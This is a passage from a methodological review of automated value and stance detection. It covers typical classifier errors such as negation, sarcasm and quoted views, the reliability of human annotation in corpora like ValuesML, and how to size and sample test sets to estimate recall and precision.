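The controlled evidence on negation comes from related tasks. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tested models on pairs of prompts that differed only in a negation such as "not", "never" or "by no means", and the models often gave the same answer to both. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models checking statements for errors wrongly rejected true statements much more often when those statements contained a negation. *Stance Drift* (2026) studied whether language models preserve a person's position when they pass on a message. The position sometimes flipped when an argument opposed a proposal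 that was itself negative, and the flipped cases often involved proposals with words like "ban". This observation comes from reading examples rather than from a controlled comparison, but it is the closest of the three to stance detection.

Flipped labels do more damage to net stance than missed ones, because each moves a text from one side to the other. If a share *e* of the supporting texts and the same share of the opposing texts flip, then

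measured net stance = (1 − 2*e*) × true net stance

A writer with 80 supporting texts and 20 opposing ones has a true net stance of +0.60. If the detector mistakes 10% of each group for the opposite stance, it counts 74 supporting and 26 opposing, and the measured net stance falls to +0.48. Equal error rates in both directions therefore make a writer who leans one way look more balanced.

#### Sarcasm and rhetorical questions

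Sarcasm is more likely to push results in one direction. The Arabic tweets in the *StanceEval 2026* competition included many mock congratulations and pious wishes that expressed fierce opposition. According to Albalawi and colleagues, encoders that relied on sentiment routinely labelled these as support. They found that strong language models with explicit instructions did better, but they based this on examining outputs, not on systematically counting errors. Borenstein's model got some sarcasm right, labelling "Respect my religion while I shove it down your throat" as negative toward tradition.

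*SarcasTraps* (2026) is a more careful test, on Turkish hate speech. The encoders missed much of the hate in sarcastic texts. Their performance did not drop sharply on new texts without sarcasm, so the change of dataset alone does not explain the misses. Prompted language models found more of the sarcastic hate, but they also flagged many harmless sarcastic remarks as hateful. If stance detectors behave the same way, an encoder will understate opposition to a value, and a language model may find opposition in friendly jokes. Switching to a language model may therefore reverse the bias instead of removing it.

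Rhetorical questions get less attention than sarcasm but may deserve more. *Echoes of Discord* (2025) studied a model that predicts how people who post hate speech will react to a reply. It looked for the causes of the model's errors in a sample of 200 cases and attributed 49% to rhetorical questions, 23% to negation and 17% to sarcasm and irony. A rhetorical question such as "Who still needs a harvest festival?" can express disapproval without a disapproving word, and a newcomer might ask the same question sincerely.

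#### Quoted views

A writer who quotes an opinion to attack it repeats the words of the person who holds it. Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them, and *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) tests whether language models can tell the two apart. On average, the models got 12% to 16% of cases wrong for hate speech and 14% to 37% for misinformation. When GPT-4 misjudged whether a statement was a use or a mention, it then misclassified the statement's content 15.8% of the time, compared with 4.5% when it judged correctly. These models are old, so current error rates may be much lower.

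One Reddit post in the examples from Borenstein and colleagues consists of two quoted sayings, the first being "The only moral abortion is MY abortion". The stance model labelled the post negative toward universalism. But people often quote that line to mock hypocrisy, in which case the writer is defending the principle that the same rules apply to everyone. Errors like this count critics of a view as its supporters, and they matter most in arguments, where people often quote their opponents.

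For news articles, an analyst has to choose whose stance to measure before counting a detector's answer as wrong. If an article quotes a minister who praises tradition, the article contains support for tradition, but the journalist hasn't expressed any.

#### Description taken for endorsement

Borenstein's system found a positive stance toward tradition in a trivia post explaining that the Tetris tune is a Russian folk song about courtship. It also found a negative stance toward hedonism in a post by someone who was depressed about never having had a birthday party and wanted to celebrate, even though the writer plainly favoured pleasure and only lacked it.

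The *StanceEval 2026* results show how large this problem can be even for strong systems. The official score averaged F1 over "favour" and "against" and ignored "none", the label for tweets that take no clear side or are off topic. On tweets about women driving, the winning team combined six recent language models and scored 0.90. With "none" included, its average fell to 0.66. Since that is the mean of three F1 scores, the F1 for "none" must have been about

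3 × 0.665 − 2 × 0.899 ≈ 0.20

Only about 34 of the 352 tweets were labelled "none", so the figure is imprecise. The winner on the other two topics, electric cars and a school calendar reform, did far better, with an implied figure of 0.76. Still, Albalawi and colleagues say the most widespread failure in the competition was classifying headlines, factual reports and rhetorical questions as for or against. The scoring encouraged this, because a team lost little by never answering "none".

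Current systems can be very good at telling support from opposition but poor at recognising that a text takes neither side. This error makes a neutral source look opinionated, and the direction depends on what the source covers. Dry reports of crime will tend to look like opposition, and dry reports of festivals like support.

#### Mild support

Some labelling instructions make it easy for a classifier to mislabel cautious support as neutral. The prompt in *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (2026) defines "neutral" as covering texts with no discernible stance, unrelated texts, mere reports and texts too ambiguous to classify. A classifier using that definition could easily label "The festival is probably worth keeping, if the council can afford it" as neutral, though it expresses support.

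A classifier can even label a supporting text as opposing. *Stance Drift* includes cases in which language models did this because the text acknowledged counterarguments. In the Arabic competition, some writers supported women's right to drive only under strict conditions, which Albalawi and colleagues suggest is one reason scores were lower on that topic. Nobody seems to have measured how often value detectors make this mistake. It probably understates the support of careful writers compared with blunt ones, so two sources that agree could get different scores because of their style.

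#### One value against another

"Let them marry whom they like, whatever their grandparents think" supports self-direction and opposes tradition. A stance-based detector can represent this if it assigns a direction to each value separately, whereas target-blind classifiers give every value in a sentence the same direction. Labelled sentences also rarely have more than one value. Only 901 of the 14,569 ValuesML test sentences do, partly because the curators kept only the dominant values. The value a writer argues against is often the less prominent one, so detectors trained on such labels will tend to find the values people favour and miss those they are willing to give up for them.

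Presence-only detectors also make the mistake of adding a value from the opposite side of the circle without good reason. In one example from the study of the circle, Yeste and Rosso's classifier correctly labelled a sentence as power–dominance, but also labelled it as benevolence–dependability and universalism–concern. Without a stance, an analyst can't tell whether such a combination reflects a real conflict between values or a false alarm.

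### What a stance label changes

Adding a stance label stops the detector from counting opposition as approval, which is a big improvement for contested values, but it doesn't completely remove any of the other errors. It can reduce topic errors if the detector has learned to recognise unrelated texts. The detector can still confuse neighbouring values and miss implied ones, because it has to identify the right value before it can classify the stance.

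Stance labels also introduce errors, such as misreading a negation or misattributing a quotation, that hardly affect a presence-only detector. "We can't let the old festival die" is about tradition whether or not the classifier understands the negation, and a quotation about tradition is about tradition whoever said it. Sarcasm is a partial exception because irony sometimes hides the moral content altogether, as *The Moralization Corpus* notes.

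| Error | Example | Detector affected | Likely bias | Effect of a stance label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition counted as expression | A rant against petty rules counts toward conformity | Presence-only | Contested values look more popular | Removes it |
| Topic word taken for a value | A church's opening hours count as tradition | Both | Overcounts values tied to common topics | Reduces it if there is an "unrelated" label |
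| Neighbouring values confused | Fear of a local burglar counts as societal security | Both | Shifts counts from one value to another | Leaves it |
| Implied value missed | "This year they held it in a car park" gets no label | Both | Undercounts, especially for subtle values | Leaves it |
| Negation misread | "We can't let the old festival die" counts as opposition | Stance-based | Pulls net stance toward zero if errors are even | Adds it |
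| Sarcasm misread | "Congratulations on wrecking the festival" counts as support for its end | Mainly stance-based | Encoders may understate opposition; language models may overstate it | Adds most of it |
| Quoted view credited to the writer | A critic who quotes a sexist remark counts as agreeing | Stance-based | Critics count as supporters of what they attack | Adds it |
| Description taken for endorsement | A fact about a folk song counts as support for tradition | Stance-based | Neutral sources look opinionated | Adds it |
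| Mild support called neutral | "The festival is probably worth keeping" counts as neutral | Stance-based | Understates support from cautious writers | Adds it |
| One direction for two opposed values | "Marry whom you like, whatever your grandparents think" counts as support for tradition | Stance-based | Hides opposition to the rejected value | Adds it |

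## Human labels as the reference

Calling any of these outputs a mistake assumes there is a right answer. For values, the only reference answers are labels assigned by people, so a detector's score is only as trustworthy as those labels.

### How experts labelled ValuesML

The ValuesML corpus has unusually careful labels. Scharfbillig and colleagues recruited 66 annotators and 21 curators with research experience in values, and divided them into nine language teams. The work had five steps:

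1. **Selection.** Team leaders chose news articles that seemed likely to express values, because a random sample would have included many market reports and sports results. Values are therefore probably more common in the corpus than in ordinary news.
2. **Training.** Annotators studied the guidelines and practised on flashcards, each with a sentence and several candidate values. Everyone then labelled the same speech by Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, and each team discussed its differences.
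3. **Marking.** Annotators highlighted passages, usually no longer than a sentence, and gave each one a value and an attainment label. They marked 43,248 passages. Two experts read 82% of the texts, but only one read 12% of them.
4. **Meetings.** Teams discussed hard cases throughout the year, and the coordinators added the decisions to the guidelines.
5. **Curation.** If two annotators had marked the same passage with the same labels, the project accepted those labels automatically. Curators settled disagreements by choosing a label, moving the passage's boundaries or discarding it. Text that the annotators had left unmarked counted as expressing no value.

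Software then split the texts into 74,231 sentences and gave each sentence the labels of any passage that covered it.

### What the agreement figures cover

Before curation, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.486 for the nineteen values and 0.546 for the ten original ones, both below the usual minimum of 0.667. The last column of the table, from Kiesel and colleagues, gives the share of sentences in the finished corpus that have at least one value.

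| Language | Alpha, nineteen values | Alpha, ten values | Sentences with a value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 0.680 | 0.696 | 61.5% |
| French | 0.656 | 0.685 | 30.4% |
| Italian | 0.609 | 0.610 | 63.2% |
| Hebrew | 0.533 | 0.557 | 85.9% |
| Bulgarian | 0.473 | 0.495 | 64.1% |
| Turkish | 0.408 | 0.463 | 47.3% |
| Dutch | 0.380 | 0.411 | 36.6% |
| English | 0.371 | 0.409 | 30.6% |
| German | 0.340 | 0.367 | 53.3% |
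| All | 0.486 | 0.546 | 51.2% |

Merging the nineteen values into ten raised alpha by only 0.06, so most of the disagreement was not about fine distinctions such as personal versus societal security. In one case, two annotators labeled a passage about getting more qualified drivers to take children to school, one as universalism–concern and the other as societal security.

Scharfbillig and colleagues calculated alpha only for pairs of passages that shared at least half of their words. This is a sensible way to handle small differences in where a passage starts and ends. Compared with requiring exact matches, it roughly doubled the number of pairs and changed alpha by only about 0.02. But if one annotator marks a sentence and the other doesn't, there is no pair to compare. The published alpha therefore measures whether annotators chose the same value when both had marked roughly the same words.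 It leaves out most disagreement over whether a value is present.

That omission could be large. Suppose two annotators read 100 sentences:

| | B marks a value | B marks nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A marks a value | 20 | 20 |
| A marks nothing | 20 | 40 |

If the two annotators choose the same value for 12 of the 20 sentences that both marked, and would agree on 10% by chance, their chance-corrected agreement is (0.60 − 0.10) / 0.90 ≈ 0.56, which is similar to the ValuesML figures. But they agree on whether a sentence expresses any value 60% of the time, when chance alone would give 52%, so kappa for that decision is only 0.17. We can't tell from the published figures whether the real annotators differed this much. Curation probably resolved many such disagreements, but where only one expert read a text, no second reading could reveal a missed value.

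### Teams with different habits

The Hebrew team marked values in 86% of sentences and the French team in 30%. Some of this difference may come from the texts themselves, since the two teams read different news. Manifestos made up about 15% of the texts in both languages, so their tendency to express more values than news articles can't explain the gap. Scharfbillig and colleagues list the annotators' sensitivity among the possible causes.

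These habits affect any comparison between languages. Societal security appears in 17.0% of Hebrew sentences and 6.5% of French ones, but among sentences with any value, the shares are about 20% and 21%. The Israeli political texts may really contain more appeals to values, or the teams may have labeled differently. We can't tell these explanations apart from the labels alone, and a detector trained on them will reproduce differences between teams along with differences between countries.

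High agreement doesn't solve this problem, because members of a team can agree closely with each other while using a stricter or looser standard than everyone else. The French and English teams marked almost the same share of sentences, even though their alphas were 0.656 and 0.371, respectively.

### Keeping only the dominant value

The ValuesML guidelines by Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues tell annotators to look for the most prominent value in a passage rather than mark every value that might be relevant. Annotators should choose two only if they are really torn between them.

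This rule leaves many second values unlabelled and also distorts the relations between values. Tradition and conformity are neighbours on Schwartz's circle, yet they are labelled together in ValuesML sentences only a third as often as expected from their separate frequencies. Achievement and power, also neighbours, are labelled together about half as often as expected. This is probably because annotators often choose one label when two compatible values fit. From these figures alone, a researcher might wrongly conclude that tradition and conformity conflict.

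Forcing a single choice creates disagreement too. When Chetvergov and colleagues checked the labels of their 1,000 Russian texts, two people per text independently picked its main value from the ten, and they agreed on 62.4% of texts (kappa = 0.58). Individual judgments matched the reference label 78.1% of the time. At least one of the two matched it for 95% of texts, but this doesn't show closer agreement, because two independent judgments with a 78.1% match rate would produce about the same figure (1 − 0.219² ≈ 95%).

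Both people chose the reference label for 611 texts, and they agreed with each other on 624, so they agreed on a different value for only 13. The reference label was usually the best single answer, even though more than a fifth of individual judgments differed from it.

### Agreement on direction

For ValuesML, Scharfbillig and colleagues report agreement on values but give no separate alpha for attainment. Labels were accepted automatically only if two annotators agreed on both the value and its attainment, so curators reviewed conflicts over attainment, but how often these occurred is unknown. The scores of about 0.83 for detecting attainment in the 2024 competition were therefore measured against labels of unknown reliability.

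For ValuePrism, Sorensen and colleagues had three crowdworkers check GPT-4's labels for whether a value supports or opposes an action, in 3,000 situations. The workers approved 95% of the labels and their raw agreement was 87%, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.12, because chance agreement is very high when nearly every answer is "correct". Approving a label is easier than choosing one, so none of these figures shows how often two people would independently choose the same label.

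### What ordinary readers see

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, measured how members of the public perceive values in posts from X (formerly Twitter). They collected 32,370 annotations from 1,079 Americans on 5,211 posts, with a median of six raters per post. For each annotation, a rater scored how strongly the post expressed each of the nineteen values, from 0 to 6. Raters first had to complete a short training exercise and rate at least two of four clear-cut posts correctly.

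For each post, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between two people's rankings of the nineteen values. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Compared with one person's ratings | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without adaptation | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o after fine-tuning | 0.294 |
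| Personalised model | 0.334 |

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on the 600 posts that raters had agreed on most. The personalised model combined its predictions with each person's answers to 25 calibration questions. The researchers chose these questions because people had disagreed on them in a pilot study.

Epstein and colleagues call their measure extremely conservative, and it can understate agreement. If one rater gives caring a 1, another gives humility a 1, and both give everything else a 0, they agree exactly on seventeen of the nineteen values, but their rank correlation is about −0.05. If both give every value a 0, they agree perfectly, but the correlation is undefined and the pair drops out of the analysis. The figures are therefore better for comparing people and models than for judging how much people agree in absolute terms.

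On the original scale, a typical rater was 1.11 points from the other raters' average, while the fine-tuned model was 0.76 points from the consensus. Raters differed most on caring and humility, at about 1.62 points each, and least on personal security, at 0.41. The personal security figure is low partly because the posts rarely expressed that value, and raters easily agree on a score of zero.

Some raters disagreed because they noticed different parts of a post. In one post, an American football player thanked his fourth-grade teacher. One rater valued the gratitude towards people who inspire us, and another saw a story about the player's success.

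The scale has no way to record opposition to a value. Epstein and colleagues screened posts with a GPT-4o prompt specifying that a post can reflect a value by supporting or opposing it. Borenstein and colleagues gave their annotators a similar rule for presence but also collected stance labels. On the 0-to-6 scale, an attack on tradition could get a 6 from someone who rates relevance and a 0 from someone who rates support. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the scale, and the study can't show whether people agree on a post's stance.

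### Experts, crowds and instructions

Expertise seems to raise agreement only a little. In *Detecting value-expressive text posts in Russian social media*, Milkova, Rudnev and Okolskaya (2023) had three experts, 304 crowdworkers and ChatGPT label 5,035 posts. The experts and the crowd agreed only moderately, and the researchers treated the experts' labels as the standard. Citing this study, Scharfbillig and colleagues put experts' advantage over non-experts at about 0.10 to 0.11 in alpha. They still prefer experts because, they argue, experts apply the theory more consistently.

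Some support for this comes from how annotators' own values affect their labels. For eight of the nineteen values, Epstein and colleagues could partly predict a person's ratings from how strongly that person held the value, which suggests that people project their values onto posts. Scharfbillig and colleagues found only weak, unsystematic links of this kind among their experts, but with 66 annotators they could have missed all but the strongest effects.

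Researchers who use crowdworkers can screen them and combine their answers. For the new arguments in ValueEval'23, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues restricted the labelling to 27 workers who had passed an earlier selection process, and 13 of them took part. They merged each set of three answers with MACE, a program that estimates each worker's reliability and gives reliable workers more weight. They also checked 727 arguments themselves, mainly because values mentioned in the conclusion had confused some workers. These steps produce cleaner labels, but MACE also gives less weight to workers whose readings are unusual but carefully considered.

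Better instructions may matter more than better annotators. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated fourteen text-labelling tasks from political science with three PhD students, 165 crowdworkers and thirteen language models. For one task, they rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the students (alpha) rose from 0.27 to 0.64, much more than the estimated advantage of experts. However, the students had already labelled the same texts once, so practice may have helped, and the task was a yes-or-no question about politics. By contrast, in the University of Helsinki's *Agree to Disagree*, researchers gave colleagues little guidance and asked them to pick up to three of 67 values for excerpts from speeches. Agreement was very poor.

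Nakamura and colleagues also found that crowdworkers agreed with the students less than recent language models did. On the seven tasks where the students agreed with each other most, their alpha was 0.61. Every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against the students. Epstein and colleagues found that unadapted GPT-4o did worse than another person, but GPT-4o is an older model and rating nineteen values is a harder task.

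### Is disagreement error or information?

In the ValueEval'23 data, one annotator labelled the argument that a multi-party system "would bring many new and fresh ideas into the forefront" as universalism, while another labelled it as achievement and personal security.

When annotators disagree about a label, the traditional view is that at least one of them is wrong and an expert should decide. Schwartz's theory defines each value, so some labels fit the definitions better than others. A researcher comparing two newspapers also needs one standard, because otherwise a difference in the results might come from the annotators rather than the newspapers. ValuesML largely follows this approach, although Scharfbillig and colleagues concede that disagreement is not solely due to error and that curators may introduce their own bias.

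The alternative, called perspectivism, treats differences between annotators as information about how people read. It holds that a majority label discards legitimate minority readings, and that a detector should predict the range of answers or the answer of a particular person. Epstein and colleagues defend this position, mainly on the evidence of their personalised model, in which a person's answers to 25 questions help predict that person's other ratings. Those answers could not help if disagreement were only random error.

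The gain from 0.294 to 0.334 suggests that some disagreement is systematic, though part of the gain may come from more training data, since the personalised model learned from ratings of about 3,000 posts and the fine-tuned one from 600. More importantly, a systematic difference may not be legitimate. Someone who consistently takes "face" to mean physical appearance gives predictable ratings but misunderstands the value. To tell legitimate differences from misunderstandings, researchers would need to correct the misunderstandings and see which differences remain.

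The choice between the two views depends on the claim. A count of how often a party appeals to security, as Schwartz defines it, needs a single documented standard. A claim about which values readers will see in a chatbot's answers needs ratings from those readers, which expert labels can't replace. Milkova and Rudnev (2026) take an intermediate approach in *Detecting Basic Values in A Noisy Russian Social Media Text Data*. They treat expert labels as a benchmark that has its own uncertainty, and use soft labels, such as 0.67 when two of three annotators say yes. This is a change from the 2023 study, which both researchers worked on.

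Publishing each annotator's labels would let other researchers choose either approach, but this is rare. Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Will Annotators Disagree?* that they knew of only one value dataset with several people's labels for each text, ValueEval'23.

### The best score a detector can reach

Low agreement limits a detector's score, but the limit is higher than the agreement between two people. Suppose each person's ratings combine a reading that everyone shares with a personal part unrelated to anyone else's. If two people's ratings have a correlation of *r*, a detector that captured the shared reading perfectly would have this correlation with one person:

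best correlation = √*r* = √0.201 ≈ 0.45

The formula is only approximate for rank correlations, but it explains how fine-tuned GPT-4o could match people better than they match each other without interpreting text better than they do. This could happen because its predictions contain less of any one person's idiosyncrasies. The formula also suggests that 0.294 leaves room for improvement before personalisation becomes necessary.

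In the check by Chetvergov and colleagues, two people agreed on 62% of texts. A detector that always gave the reference label would have matched a single person on 78% of texts, so it would appear to be wrong on the other 22% if judged against that person's labels. Combining several people's labels reduces this problem because individual mistakes partly cancel out.

For ValuesML, alpha omits most disagreement about whether a value is present, so it can't be used to calculate the ceiling. The best macro-F1 in the 2024 competition was 0.39, and it is unclear how much of the gap between 0.39 and 1 comes from the labels. A direct way to find out would be to have a second team label some of the texts without seeing the existing labels, then score the new labels as if they were a detector's output. In the invented example of 100 sentences, each annotator would have an F1 of 2 × 20 / (40 + 40) =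 0.50 against the other for the presence of any value, so a detector that scored 0.50 would be doing about as well as a second person.

### Predicting which texts people will dispute

If researchers could tell in advance which texts will divide annotators, they could collect extra labels for those texts and fewer for the rest. Homayounirad and colleagues tested two ways to predict disagreement on ValueEval'23, using eight common values and the four annotators who had labelled the most arguments in common. One way is to train models that imitate each annotator and see where their predictions differ. The other is to train a classifier on whether the annotators disagreed.

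The direct classifiers did far better, with an average F1 of 0.70 for a plain BERT model and 0.80 for Llama 3.1 8B. Imitating the annotators gave 0.25 to 0.36, below the 0.51 for random guessing, probably because small errors in each imitation add up to many false disputes and hide real ones. The direct classifiers' scores may be inflated, because the researchers added paraphrases to balance the training data, and the random baseline's precision of just over 0.5 for every value suggests that the test data were balanced too. Homayounirad and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell real differences in reading from careless mistakes using their labels.

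Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a SEAT*, gave a language model a person's labels for a text's sentiment, emotion, argument and topic, and had it predict which values that person would identify in the text. Giving the model a few examples with all four kinds of label improved its predictions, but the study covered only 50 texts and five annotators.

Nakamura and colleagues instead use disagreement between language models, which requires no training. If a share *p* of the models answers yes, they measure disagreement as 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. On the more reliable tasks, average disagreement among the models was 0.075 for texts the three students agreed on and 0.250 for texts that divided them. The second figure is close to the 0.26 that an 11–2 split among the thirteen models gives. The method can miss texts that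 all the models misread in the same way, so researchers still need to check a random sample by hand.

Some texts will remain ambiguous even with good instructions. For these, Nakamura and colleagues recommend reporting a range instead of forcing a label. If 300 of 1,000 answers clearly express tradition and another 100 could reasonably count either way, the prevalence of tradition is between 30% and 40%.

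## Testing a detector on individual texts

Once people have labelled some texts, a researcher can run the detector on the same texts and count its mistakes. Most of the ways this test can mislead involve the choice of texts, because a detector can score well on one set and fail on the texts it was built for.

A basic test has five steps:

1. Set aside whole documents for the test before training starts.
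2. Label texts from the place where the detector will be used, such as forum posts or chatbot answers, without showing annotators the detector's output.
3. Fix the threshold on other labelled texts, then run the detector on the test texts and count how often each reference label meets each output.
4. Calculate precision, recall and F1 for each class, with a margin of error.
5. Score a few simple programs, and if possible a second person, on the same texts.

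Splitting the data by whole documents matters because sentences from one article share names, topics and phrases. If nine sentences about a banned procession are in the training data, the detector may classify the tenth correctly just because it mentions the procession. The official split of ValuesML, which Yeste and Rosso use, has 1,603 documents for training, 523 for validation and 522 for testing.

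The margin of error should also account for which sentences come from the same document. Ninety-six opposing sentences from ten editorials carry less information than ninety-six from separate articles. Yeste and Rosso therefore use a bootstrap over documents. A program draws whole documents at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score. It does this many times to see how much the score varies.

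Labelling texts from the setting where a detector will be used takes more work than reusing an existing dataset, but the work can be reduced. Epstein and colleagues had each participant rate 30 randomly drawn posts from X. Raters first judged broad groups of values, then saw the finer values in a group only if they had marked that group as expressed. This makes rating nineteen values manageable, but a rater who overlooks a group never sees the values inside it.

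### Reading the results for stance

The table shows a hypothetical test on 1,000 random posts about village life, with separate labels for posts that are neutral on tradition and posts unrelated to it.

| Reference label | Output: supports | Output: opposes | Output: neutral | Output: unrelated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports | 60 | 6 | 10 | 24 | 100 |
| Opposes | 9 | 24 | 5 | 12 | 50 |
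| Neutral | 10 | 6 | 20 | 14 | 50 |
| Unrelated | 16 | 12 | 12 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 95 | 48 | 47 | 810 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is 86%, but a program that always answered "unrelated" would get 80%. F1 is 0.62 for support, 0.49 for opposition and 0.41 for neutral posts. Researchers should report these three scores separately, because an average over all four classes would include the 0.94 for unrelated posts, which is easy to achieve.

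Even separate F1 scores don't show how often the detector mistakes opposition for support or support for opposition, which is the most damaging kind of error. Of the 50 opposing posts, the detector labels 24 correctly, 9 as support, and 17 as neutral or unrelated. If it had labeled all 26 missed posts as support, its recall for opposition would still be 0.48, but it would distort net stance far more. It labels 18% of opposing posts as support and only 6% of supporting posts as opposition, so it makes writers look fonder of tradition than they are.

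A useful baseline for a two-stage detector keeps the first stage and labels every detection supportive. In this example, this baseline would have an F1 of 0.52 for support, not far below the detector's 0.62, and 0 for opposition. The stance model improves results almost entirely in the opposing class, so the test needs enough opposing texts.

Scores for single values need margins of error as well. When Chetvergov and colleagues checked their reference labels, at least one of two people agreed with the label for 95.0% of the 1,000 texts (95% confidence interval 93.5% to 96.2%). The figure for individual values ranged from 88% to 99%. Each of the ten values had only 100 texts, so the interval around the 88% runs from about 80% to 93%, several times as wide as the interval for all 1,000 texts.

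### How many texts a test needs

The margin of error for recall depends on the number of true cases in the test, and not directly on the number of texts. Malhotra and Indrayan (2010), in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*, give a formula for medical tests that works just as well here, since sensitivity is another name for recall:

texts needed = 1.96² × recall × (1 − recall) / (margin² × prevalence)

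The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, and the researcher has to guess the recall in advance. Estimating a recall of about 0.80 to within 0.08 requires 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0064 ≈ 96 true cases. If 5% of texts oppose the value, a random sample needs about 1,920 texts (96 / 0.05) to contain that many.

| Share of texts that oppose the value | Texts for a margin of ±0.08 | Texts for a margin of ±0.04 |
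|---|---|---|
| 20% | 480 | 1,920 |
| 5% | 1,920 | 7,680 |
| 1% | 9,600 | 38,400 |
| 0.2% | 48,000 | 192,000 |

Halving the margin of error requires four times as many cases. The last row roughly matches humility in the ValuesML test set, which has only 31 true cases, so a recall of 0.80 has a margin of ±0.14. That margin is for detecting presence alone, and splitting the cases by direction would widen it because each group would be smaller.

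These numbers are slightly too low. A random sample of 1,920 texts will contain fewer than 96 true cases about half the time. The formula is also approximate. For an expected recall of 0.50, a prevalence of 5% and a margin of ±0.10, it gives 1,920 texts, while the tables in *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning* give 2,080. Labelling 10% more texts than the formula suggests is an easy precaution.

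Planning the sample for a value of average frequency doesn't work either. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* evaluates a test for many infections at once, with a sample planned for an average prevalence of 10%. By the formula, that requires 1,383 participants, and an infection found in 1% of them would turn up only about 14 times. The protocol therefore allowed the addition of stored specimens known to be positive and artificial ones made in the laboratory. A text study can similarly collect more of the rare cases on purpose and add test sentences written for the study.

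Estimating precision requires labeling far fewer texts than estimating recall. The researcher draws a random sample of the texts that the detector flagged and checks how many were flagged correctly. About 96 flagged texts are enough to estimate a precision of 0.80 to within 0.08, however rare the value is.

### Why flagged texts can't reveal recall

Labeling only flagged texts saves work, because most of the others are irrelevant, but it can't measure the detector's recall. Any true cases the detector missed are among the unflagged texts, so its recall on the flagged ones is always 100%.

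*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) shows how many toxic comments a simple filter can miss. The filter removes online comments that contain any of ten keywords. Wei and colleagues ran it on about 1.7 million comments that people had already labelled, of which about 100,000 were toxic. It removed 57,000 comments, 58% of them toxic. Someone who inspected only the removed comments would think the filter mediocre but usable. But it missed some 67,000 toxic comments among the 1.6 million it left alone, so its recall was 33%, even though its accuracy was nearly 95%.

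Only 4.1% of the remaining comments were toxic, so finding the missed ones by random sampling is slow. Enriched sampling speeds this up by labelling a larger share of the texts that are likely to be true cases, then using weights to undo the imbalance. If a band of *N* texts contributes *n* labelled ones, each labelled text stands for *N* / *n* texts. Here is an invented example with 100,000 posts, sorted by the probability that a detector gives to "opposes tradition":

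| Detector's probability | Posts | Labelled | Weight | Opposing posts found | Estimated opposing posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more (flagged) | 4,000 | 200 | 20 | 120 | 2,400 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 16,000 | 400 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 |
| Below 0.1 | 80,000 | 400 | 200 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | | 165 | 5,000 |

The estimated recall is 2,400 / 5,000 = 0.48. Without the weights it would be 120 / 165 = 0.73, which is much too high because the sample contains far too many posts that are easy to detect. The margin of error is about ±0.10. A random sample would need about 1,950 posts for the same margin, so enrichment roughly halved the work.

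The estimated recall depends heavily on the five opposing posts found in the bottom band. If the annotators had found seven, the estimate would be 0.44, and if they had found three, it would be 0.52. Skipping the band because so few of its posts are opposing would raise the estimate to 0.60, since the band holds a fifth of all the opposing posts.

Wei and colleagues tested several versions of this method and found that they reduced the labelling needed, compared with random sampling, by between zero and one half. They recommend using bands with equal numbers of texts and labelling a small pilot sample from each band to find out where more labels would help most. Because people still assign the labels, an inaccurate or unfair program for sorting texts into bands doesn't bias the estimate, but only makes it less precise.

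*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) shows how much sampling by band helps when true cases are rare. The researchers tested how well a model found paragraphs about wages in notes of meetings with firms. They compared a sample of 600 random paragraphs with a sample of 60 from each of ten bands, and repeated both procedures 1,000 times. Both gave the right recall on average (0.95), but the typical error was 0.034 with random sampling and 0.014 with sampling by band. Their method for F1 is less convincing, since they took a weighted average of the F1 in each band, which doesn't give the overall F1. It is safer to weight the counts first and calculate one F1 from the totals.

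Sampling within a band can also favour the texts that the detector seems most likely to get wrong. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines this approach with bands to estimate classifiers' overall error rates. With 100 labels on a set of handwritten digits, the combination was about nine times as efficient as random sampling. On a breast cancer dataset, favouring likely errors without bands did slightly worse than random sampling, and adding bands corrected this. In two of the six datasets, though, bands made the estimate less efficient at some sample sizes.

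All of this requires the researcher to know each text's chance of selection, which means setting it beforehand. Many labelled sets are not built this way. For instance, somebody may have labelled the texts for which the model's predictions were least certain, in order to improve its training. *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026) examines whether weights estimated afterwards can correct the accuracy estimate from such a set. One kind of weight brought the estimate close to the true accuracy when recordings had been chosen for their variety, but did not correct it at all when they had been chosen because the classifier's predictions were uncertain.

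### How Borenstein and colleagues tested their system

Borenstein and colleagues tested their two-stage Reddit system more thoroughly than most and published the details, so it is a good case to study. Their presence model had a macro-F1 of 0.76 on held-out data of the kind it was trained on. They rightly did not take this as evidence of how well the model would work on Reddit, and they criticised an earlier study for applying a similar model to Reddit without testing it there directly.

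The researchers ran the presence model on 10,000 posts and 10,000 comments. For each value, they picked three items: one with a probability above 0.8, one between 0.4 and 0.6, and one below 0.2. They had considered labelling a random sample of posts but decided against it because too few would express any given value. Three of the researchers ranked the three items by how strongly each expressed the value, ignoring stance. They did this five times per value, so each person made 50 rankings.

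The annotators' rankings had an average correlation of 0.63 with each other, and the model's ranking had a correlation of 0.51 with the annotators' average ranking. With three items, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5, a complete reversal gives −1, and random orderings average 0. A model that swapped one pair of neighbours every time would therefore score about the same as this one.

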